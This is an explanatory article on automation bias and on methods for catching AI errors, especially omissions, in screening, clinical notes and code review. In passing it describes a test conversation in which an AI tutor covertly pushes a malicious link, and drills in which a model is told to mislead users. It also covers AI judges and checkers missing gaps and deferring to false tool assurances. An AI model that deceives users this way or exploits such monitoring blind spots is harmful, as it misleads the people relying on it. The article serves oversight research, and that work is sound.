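| Passed a healthy breast | 998 | Added 55 false alarms (6%) |

Second readers overturned wrong AI opinions more readily than wrong human ones. After adjusting for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reader was the AI. But this was mainly because second readers removed the AI's false alarms, so it is evidence that people resist commission errors.

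The evidence on omission errors is more limited, because the table combines cancers missed by the AI with cancers missed by radiologists. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did, which implies about 28 and 17 missed cancers, respectively. The AI had marked 13 of the 28, but the second reader dismissed them. That leaves about 15 that both the AI and the second reader missed, compared with 17 that two radiologists missed. Second readers don't seem to have been more reassured by an unmarked image from the AI than by one from a colleague.

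The second readers may have found both too reassuring. They found 38% of the missed cancers, but all of them saw a first result, so there is no unaided baseline for comparison. A radiologist reading the same images without any marks might not have found more, because cancers that one reader misses tend to be hard to spot, but it is possible.

Second readers seemed to correct more errors when they knew whether the first reader was the AI or a person. Sossavi and colleagues report that the correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% with this knowledge. These rates are hard to reconcile with the table, in which second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%. However, a separate analysis also favoured disclosure, with odds of a correct decision about 40% higher. Labelling AI results takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even though the benefit is uncertain.

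Using the AI as first reader had a higher price. At a realistic cancer rate, the arrangement would recall about 208 women per 1,000, compared with 168 when a radiologist read first. Both rates are far above those in ordinary screening, partly because the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. (The research team included the AI's manufacturer, Hera-MI.)

The main drawback of truly independent reading is the work of handling disagreements. Sossavi and colleagues cite ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which an AI replaced one of two radiologists. This halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but arbitration rose by 38%. In another evaluation of AI as an independent reader, total human readings fell by 41% and arbitration rose by 11%. Independence can also be lost during arbitration. A later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD found that the radiologists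 who discussed disputed cases gave less weight to the AI's flags than to a colleague's.

A screening programme could avoid arbitration by recalling everyone either reader flags. In the example of 10,000 cases, the independent reader would then add seven problems to the 90 that the AI found, along with about 446 false alarms. That is about 64 false alarms for each additional problem found, a ratio that may be acceptable in cancer screening but would be far too high when checking invoices for spelling mistakes.

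### Splitting the task

Another way to stop an AI's answer from steering people is to ask them about parts of the problem and combine the answers afterwards. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 122 questions that GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, was least confident about. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously.

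The model split each question into an average of about nine sub-questions. Some participants had to answer the sub-questions on which the model had low confidence, roughly a fifth of the total, and the model combined their answers with its own to produce a final answer. Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, with a short explanation of each, and another group worked without help.

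| Share of final answers that were correct | All 122 questions | 46 the AI got right | 76 the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the top two answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| People given sub-questions | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 100% | 0% |

Showing the top two answers worked much better overall than splitting the task. On the questions the AI got wrong, chance could explain all the differences between the groups.

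Xu and colleagues say in their results that people given sub-questions did not see the model's answers, but they describe an interface that showed the model's proposed answer beside each sub-question. Participants can't have seen the final answer, because the model produced it only afterwards, but they may have deferred to the model's answers to the sub-questions.

The researchers conclude that showing the top two answers caused overreliance, because it helped significantly only when the model was right. Participants also adopted a suggestion in 61% of their answers to questions the model got wrong. But even on those questions, they did slightly better than people who saw no suggestions, so on average the suggestions caused no additional errors.

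Despite that average, people who saw suggestions did worse on some questions. On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, most unaided people were right but most people who saw two wrong suggestions were wrong. Some of these questions involved tedious reasoning that the suggestions let people skip. Few people answered each question, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

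Splitting the task led to wrong answers on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour, although unaided people were right about half the time. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the question into ten parts about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

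This omission error is unusual because the AI left the essential question off its list, so the people working through the list had nothing to prompt them to ask it. Excluding those 17 questions, the group given sub-questions was right about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for unaided people and 33% for those shown the top two answers. Some of the improvement over unaided people came from the model, which answered nearly all of the sub-questions itself on the questions about long texts, where splitting helped most.

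Splitting may therefore suit tasks whose parts are known in advance, such as looking up several facts and combining them. For open-ended review, someone who knows the review's purpose should write the list of questions, so splitting saves much less effort.

### Explanations

An AI tool can also explain its answer. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, explanations help people when using them takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a good reason to scrutinise the output. In the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, a useful explanation lowers c, the time and effort a check takes. If a summary lists a blood thinner and links to the line of the patient's record that mentions it, the doctor can confirm the entry in seconds.

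An explanation that is hard to check can do harm. *Who Does What?* (2026) warns that people may accept wrong predictions because they believe the model's explanation faithfully describes how it reached its decision. They then treat a fluent but mistaken argument as further evidence for the wrong prediction.

Links to sources seem to be a more reliable kind of help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with ChatGPT, and in 11 instances they answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong. In seven of those, they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer at first but corrected it after checking the sources. Eleven instances are very few, though,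 and they don't show how often people checked the sources and still got the answer wrong.

This evidence also concerns commission errors, since it is about wrong answers that people avoided accepting. Explanations are of limited help with omissions, because a model can explain only what it took into account. For example, a model might overlook the page that mentions a patient's penicillin allergy and leave the allergy out of its summary. It could still justify every medicine it listed with a correct link. A doctor could check all of these links without finding the allergy, and might then feel more confident in the summary.

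If the model instead considered the allergy and left it out as unimportant, it could report that decision, and the doctor could overrule it. But most explanations cover what is in an answer, so the doctor would have to ask what the model had left out. The reply would still not include a page the model had overlooked.

### Warnings

The easiest practice is to warn people. In an experiment described in Scientific American, Boston University researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and often gets complex mathematics wrong. The students then used it for related tasks. Those warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit, which imitated a workplace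 deadline, had kept them from checking.

Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, wrote, "Our findings suggest that awareness alone isn't enough." The study reported whether students checked, so even the warning that increased checking may not have led them to find more errors. A student could check every statement in a summary against the source and still not notice that the summary left out the main finding.

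The short disclaimers that chatbots display may achieve less. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) put the result of their randomised trial in their paper's title, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A simple disclaimer did not change how much a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning. A fuller warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

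Less trust in AI therefore doesn't guarantee more resistance to its mistakes, but people's existing attitudes do seem to matter. Scientific American also describes an image-classification experiment in which the advice was right only half the time. People with a favourable view of AI did worse than people with a less favourable one, but only when they believed the advice came from an AI. A warning may lower the trust people report without giving them the habits of a long-time sceptic.

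A warning might work better if people can act on it. In *Chat but Verify*, an experiment with 477 people, a chatbot spread misinformation, and some participants could or had to use a feature for verifying it. Using the feature made them find the chatbot's information less credible. This result concerns credibility, though, not whether people noticed omissions, and a feature for verifying statements gives people nothing to click on when a statement is missing.

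Longer training has not clearly solved the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, reasoned less well about cases when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison. The prescribing experiment's results on omission errors are discouraging, since students missed most of the dangerous medicines when the alerts were faulty, even though they had been told always to double-check.

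### Accountability

Accountability gives people a reason to check, but its effect depends on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both omission and commission errors. Automation bias was lower among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy. This is one of the few encouraging results from research that included omission errors.

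The result with students contrasts with the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which accountability the researchers imposed on airline pilots had no significant effect. One possible reason is that pilots are already accountable for their passengers' lives, so an interview about a simulated flight added little, while students taking part for course credit had more room to try harder.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable to identify targets in simulated combat. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable. The result covers identification errors in general, so it doesn't establish an effect on omission errors. The researchers were mainly concerned about people following bad advice.

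Feedback after each item and cash for correct answers both reduced people's deference to faulty AI in research at the Wharton School, but neither eliminated it, according to Scientific American. The small bonus in the experiment on emissions figures made no difference. Few workplaces can give feedback on every item, since someone has to know the right answer already.

Many employers hold people accountable for speed instead. Elaine Duffus of the information company Wolters Kluwer said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people rewarded for getting through a process quickly will probably defer to the AI. In the company's survey of 230 American bank professionals, 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, and 27% chose misaligned incentives, which may be much the same problem.

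Checking properly can also take more time than the AI saves. Patrick Hall, of the George Washington University School of Business, gave American Banker the hypothetical example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who spends 11 hours verifying them. An employer that reports only the three minutes is unlikely to allow 11 hours for checking, so making the reviewer accountable for errors would mainly determine who gets the blame.

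A manager can hold reviewers accountable only for missed problems that are later discovered, and many never are. One solution is to plant some problems in places the manager knows.

### Seeded errors

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage during ordinary work. The software immediately reveals the test if the screener reports the weapon, or shows what they missed if they pass the bag. This gives the airport a detection rate for each screener and gives screeners a reason to keep looking.

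In the experiments on rare targets, people missed a smaller share of targets when targets were more common, so test images could reduce misses by making weapons seem less rare. It is harder to show that screeners then find more real weapons, because real weapons are rare and nobody has a count of the ones that get through. Screeners may also learn to recognise the inserted pictures.

The method can work in medicine, at least for measuring miss rates. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with cancer to radiologists' ordinary work. An audit of ordinary cases would have needed thousands of mammograms and years of follow-up to estimate the same miss rate.

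Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose reliance drills for AI advice. An organisation secretly puts mistakes into the AI's output and sees whether users reject them, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. Someone can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead the user. In one example, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, was instructed to mislead and gave the wrong heart disorder as the cause of an abnormal heart sound, with a short, plausible explanation.

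Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic and the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a hospital manager could time the drills to avoid emergencies, or let some doctors suspend them. In nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. After each drill, the organisation would repair any harm and explain the exercise to the user. People who failed would first get a warning and later, if necessary, a course.

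Even if no patient comes to harm, the drills could make staff anxious about being tricked, lead them to reject good advice, or prompt them to switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Leigh Coney, a consultant who makes a similar proposal in American Banker, would share the results anonymously with the whole team, which might reduce the anxiety. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after verifying an output, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. Neither proposal includes a trial showing that drills reduce missed errors.

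Both proposals mostly concern errors that someone adds to the output. To test for omission errors, an organisation would have to remove something, such as one of the software's correct marks or an allergy from a summary. It would keep the original so that it could restore the missing item before anyone acted on the reviewer's decision.

Such a test could also show roughly how many real omissions remain. If reviewers notice 12 of 20 deletions, their detection rate is about 60%, although with so few deletions the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they also find nine real omissions in the same summaries, the total is probably about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15, which leaves about six undetected.

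This estimate is probably too optimistic. An organisation can delete only what the AI included, and people and AI often miss the same things. The AI's own omissions may therefore be harder to notice than the deleted items, in which case more than six remain.

A failed drill also doesn't prove that the doctor deferred to the AI. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone, but a doctor who misses an allergy deleted from the summary might have missed it in the full record too. To find out whether relying on the summary caused the misses, the organisation would have to give the same records to comparable doctors without the AI summary.

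Frequent testing also changes the detection rate it measures, because reviewers who expect a deletion in one summary out of 20 have a good reason to search the record. Reviewers who expect no deletions don't have that reason, so the measured rate may be accurate only while the tests continue.

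## Methods for finding what is missing

A missing fact leaves nothing on the page to inspect, so even a determined reviewer has to work out what the text should contain before judging whether anything is missing. A reviewer who skips this step can sincerely report that nothing is.

AI reviewers also have trouble noticing what is missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. Language models noticed added wrong answers six to seven times as often as they noticed that right answers had been removed. The models also reported errors in correct keys. Their detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for added answers but by only 9 for removed ones, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

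### Listing what should be there

To find omissions, the reviewer goes through the source, lists the facts that a complete answer must contain, and checks the answer for each one. This replaces the open question of what is missing with many closed questions about whether the answer includes a particular fact.

Suppose a woman of 62 tells her doctor that she has had a cough for three weeks and coughed up a little blood on Tuesday. Penicillin gives her a rash. She takes ramipril for her blood pressure and apixaban, a blood thinner. The doctor hears crackles in her right lung, prescribes doxycycline for five days and orders a chest X-ray. The doctor also advises her to avoid ibuprofen because of the apixaban, and to come back at once if she becomes breathless. An AI scribe drafts this note:

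> History: cough for three weeks. Medicines: ramipril. Examination: crackles in right lung. Plan: probable chest infection; doxycycline for five days; chest X-ray; avoid ibuprofen because of apixaban.

Everything in the note is true, so a doctor who verifies it line by line will find nothing wrong. Checking it against a list from the consultation gives a different result:

| Fact from the consultation | Importance | In the note? |
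|---|---|---|
| Cough for three weeks | Supporting | Yes |
| Coughed up blood | Critical | No |
| Rash from penicillin | Critical | No |
| Takes ramipril | Supporting | Yes |
| Takes apixaban | Critical | Only in the plan |
| Crackles in right lung | Supporting | Yes |
| Doxycycline for five days | Critical | Yes |
| Chest X-ray | Critical | Yes |
| Avoid ibuprofen | Supporting | Yes |
| Return if breathless | Critical | No |

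Whoever writes the list has to work from the consultation and should not have seen the note. A list built from the note will include only what the note already contains, so checking the note against it will find nothing missing.

Lists can have omissions too. If the reviewer forgets the allergy while writing the list, checking the items won't reveal that it's missing. Chen and colleagues found that language models are worse at producing a complete list than at judging its items one by one. They showed models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in one family had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged each word separately and 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit the rule. An F1 score of 1 means that a model found every correct item and added no wrong ones. The gap nearly disappeared for a newer model, GPT-5.1, when it could reason before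 answering.

The same models scored about 0.99 when they wrote the rule as a short program and let the program pick the words. This suggests leaving the predictable part of a list to ordinary software. A program can reliably check that every note has an entry for allergies, even if the entry is "none known". But no standard form would have an entry for the blood this patient coughed up on Tuesday, so someone still has to review the consultation.

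### AI judges and notes with a known gap

Fox and colleagues compared the open question with the list on 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair was a verified note on a consultation and a copy with one planted error. The researchers removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. An AI model acting as judge read each note alongside the transcript.

The researchers first tried eight designs of judge that did not use a list. The designs varied in whether the judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note or also whether anything important was missing, whether it gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The researchers measured paired discrimination, which is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the correct one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The designs scored 0.79–0.94 for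 added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 for omissions.

People may not have this particular weakness, since the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed omissions and other errors about equally often.

In ordinary use, a judge gets one note and no correct copy to compare it with. The design with the best paired discrimination flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two designs flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 32% of the complete notes.

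Rewording the instructions hardly helped. Composo, the researchers' company, already used a judge whose instructions said "omissions are NOT errors". The judge's paired discrimination on omissions was 0.52 with that line, 0.51 without it, and 0.56 when the instructions told it to report omissions.

Listing the facts worked better, and the researchers tested two versions. In the first version, one step lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note, a second removes weak items and grades the rest by importance, and a third looks for each remaining fact in the note. This version flags the note if any critical fact is absent. In the second version, a single prompt tells the model to list the facts and check the note for them. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote this prompt, which worked well only when the model was allowed to reason.

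| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best design without a list | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listing and checking in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate steps cost about 45 cents a note, and the single prompt costs about 5 cents. The separate steps produce fewer false alarms and identify the missing fact. The single prompt gives only a score, so the doctor still has to find the gap.

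Both methods missed most of the omissions. Of the 293 notes with an omission in the main test, the separate steps missed 221 and the single prompt missed 185. Both did better on critical omissions, with the separate steps catching 40% and the single prompt 59%.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, close to the rate in the audit of commercial scribes. At the rates in the table, the separate steps would flag 37 of those notes and 23 complete ones. The 940 unflagged notes would include 113 with an omission, or 12%, compared with 15% of all notes. With the single prompt, 11% of the unflagged notes would have an omission. A doctor who read unflagged notes less carefully would therefore be relying on very weak evidence and could easily miss more omissions than the tool had caught.

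The list alone produced only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It reached 0.79 when the model had to give a separate verdict on each fact. With extra reasoning but no list, it was 0.67. If people behave similarly, which this study did not test, a form that requires an answer for every item should work better than a checklist that reviewers only read.

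The way the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. A typical list had about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changed the share of facts present, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for incomplete ones. In a smaller test, flagging notes whose share fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% of those with an omission, while flagging any note missing even one critical fact caught 20.6%. Both methods had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

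Neither method worked for facts like the apixaban in the example, which is missing from the list of medicines but appears in the plan. In 57 notes, the researchers had removed a fact's main statement and left a full restatement elsewhere. The separate steps caught none of these omissions and the single prompt caught four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. The surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading, and a doctor who looks only at the medicines won't see it, though one could argue that such a note isn't deficient. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which in the example means asking whether apixaban is in the list of medicines, not just somewhere in the note.

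On real notes from commercial scribes, both methods flagged far more. The separate steps flagged 52% of the 87 notes with a verified omission and 22% of the 174 that an earlier panel of models had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the flagged notes that the panel had cleared may contain real omissions, because the panel had applied a strict standard. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32% and 5%. A hospital would therefore need a carefully checked set of its own notes to choose the cut-off.

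The list may also help less when the judge is a better model. With a Gemini model as the judge, an ordinary prompt caught 16.5% of the notes with an omission and the separate steps caught 22.1%, both with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. A list of required facts doesn't help find invented content, because an invented symptom leaves every required fact in place. The separate steps therefore scored only 0.66 on added or altered content. The doctor or another judge still has to check each statement in the note against the consultation.

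### When the original is available for comparison

A scribe's note isn't meant to reproduce the whole consultation, so judges have to decide what belongs in it. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by removing about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. They gave 14 language models the original and the shortened copy, and asked which lines were missing.

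The best model at finding missing content, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 70%. Three models were also tested on finding inserted lines, and they scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. The same three scored between 30% and 74% on poems with missing lines.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate parts of a text to one another, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. When they marked each place where a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a marker also shows where to look and would help any reader.

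Newer results suggest that the limit is not fundamental. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI evaluations reproducible, repeated the test with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 99% on poems and 100% on numbers, although an earlier run had gone much worse until the researchers used smaller batches and checked that no answers were missing. On code it scored only 23% or 45%, depending on the instructions, because of false alarms. It found at least 93% of the missing lines, but its lists contained 13 to 26 lines when fewer than four were missing on average. A reviewer could work through such a list, so the model is much better at finding omissions than the F1 score suggests.

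Other recent models still have trouble finding missing text. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on contracts, code and mathematics problems. They report that the models were well short of perfect at finding missing lines, but nearly perfect at finding lines inserted in code. Stray spaces inside words made the models worse at finding missing lines in contracts. Software often introduces such spaces when it reads scanned pages, and old patient records and legal files often contain them. A moderate number of spaces did more harm than a space between every two letters.

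When an AI edits a contract or a computer program, a simple tool can compare the new version with the original line by line and show every deletion, without using a language model. The reviewer then only has to decide which deletions matter.

Even when an AI is told exactly what to look for in an image, it can fail to notice that the item is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on 452 images, each with an essential part edited out, by asking whether that part was visible. The models answered correctly for 40% to 70% of the edited images, with an average of 51%, and for at least 94% of the unedited ones. Three human annotators answered correctly for 98% of the edited images. The models may have answered from what such objects normally look like. An AI that checks photographs against a list of required items, for example in a building inspection, could therefore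 tick off a part that isn't there.

### AI checkers that trust another tool

An AI checker often receives the output of other software, and it may defer to that output as people do. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with language models that looked for security flaws in code. Many such flaws are omissions, such as copying data into memory without first checking that it fits.

The researchers used 916 pairs of functions (short pieces of a program), each pair made up of a flawed version and its corrected version. They gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely described the missing safety check as present in a flawed function, or as missing from a corrected one. To isolate the effect of the notes being false, the researchers compared both kinds with true notes about the same operations.

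False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Liu and Gao explain that a model responds to a false alarm by looking for the check and finding it, but has no reason to look after a false assurance. The models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

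This resembles human omission errors, except that the analyser made an explicit false statement. The experiment doesn't show whether a model also searches less when a tool reports nothing.

A checklist from the tool may even do harm. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, a model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without the analyser's notes and in 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, the model judged only five or six pairs correctly, because it labelled more functions safe once it had finished the list. This small test suggests why the source of a list matters. Fox and colleagues' lists covered what the note had to contain, while this one covered what the analyser had examined, so completing it showed nothing about other flaws.

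Telling the models to verify assurances instead of trusting them raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the improvement did not hold up on new data. Having a model check each note against the code in a separate step, and then showing which notes were wrong, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this method raised accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could be due to chance.

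Companies could also withhold the analyser's notes until the model has made its own judgement. They would probably lose little accuracy, since true notes improved it by only two points.

### Sampling the passed items

None of these checkers finds everything, so an organisation also needs to know how many problems remain among the items an AI has passed. Lawyers who use software to pick out the relevant documents in a lawsuit can estimate how many it missed with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the software marked as irrelevant.

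If a share p of the passed items have a problem, the chance that n random items include none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of passed items have problems, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing none. Finding no problems in such a sample therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 1%. For any sample of n items with no problems, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. Among 100,000 passed items, a limit of 1% still allows up to 1,000 problems.

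This can make a large difference to the software's sensitivity, so a useful sample has to be large when problems are rare. Suppose the lawyers found 900 relevant documents among those that the software flagged. Its sensitivity is 100% if the passed documents contain no others, but 47% (900 ÷ 1,900) if they contain 1,000 more. A clean sample of 300 is compatible with both. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 100 documents and show that the sensitivity was probably at least 90%.

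An organisation can spread this work over time. A hospital that checks 300 passed notes a month will have checked 3,600 after a year, enough to bring the limit down to about 0.08% if it finds nothing. But it can combine the samples only if neither the AI nor the kind of patient has changed, so it should start a new count after a software update.

The calculation assumes that the people who check the sample miss nothing. If they catch only 70% of problems, the limit after a clean sample of 300 rises from 1% to about 1.4%, or 1,400 items in 100,000. They should check each item against its source, using a list if the problem could be an omission. They also shouldn't know that the AI passed the item, because they may then check it less carefully, as other people do. Mixing in items the AI flagged hides which ones it passed and gives the checkers some problems to find.

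The sample has to be random, because the error rate among items that looked suspicious doesn't apply to the rest. If some groups, such as scanned records, are known to be riskier, the organisation can draw a separate random sample from each group.

Sampling can estimate how many problems were missed, but it finds very few of them. If 1,000 problems remained among 100,000 items, a random sample of 300 would contain about three.

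### Estimating misses from two checkers

Two checkers who work separately can also provide an estimate, without an answer key. Suppose the first finds 40 problems in a set of documents, the second finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second checker found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If the second checker also found 60% of all the problems, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. In general,

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

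Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different problems, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and counting the marked ones in a second catch. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and anywhere from zero to about nine problems could plausibly remain.

The estimate is reliable only if the second checker doesn't know what the first one found. Suppose the second checker sees the first one's list and defers to it, confirming more of its items and searching less elsewhere. The second checker still reports 30 problems, but 29 of them are now on the first list. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 ÷ 29, or about 41. The checkers have found 41 different problems, which leaves nine of the 50 undiscovered, more than twice as many as before. But because the estimated total is also about 41, almost none appear to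 be missing.

An organisation that uses an AI as one of its checkers needs to have the person and the AI check some cases separately, as in independent double reading.

Even when two checkers work independently, the estimate is too low if the same problems are hard for both. Suppose there are 50 easy problems, of which each checker finds 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each checker finds 50 problems, and about 41 of these are the same, so together they find about 59. The formula gives a total of 61, which suggests that only two problems remain, when 41 actually do.

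AI models seem to share blind spots. In *MissingBench-Verified*, all nine models failed on 73 of the 452 edited images. If their errors had been unrelated, all nine would have failed on fewer than one image, given their individual error rates. Two AI checkers, even from different companies, may therefore agree closely and miss the same things. The estimate is best treated as a minimum, and it is more informative when the checkers work in different ways, as when a person reads the patient's record and a program compares the note with the pharmacy's list of medicines.
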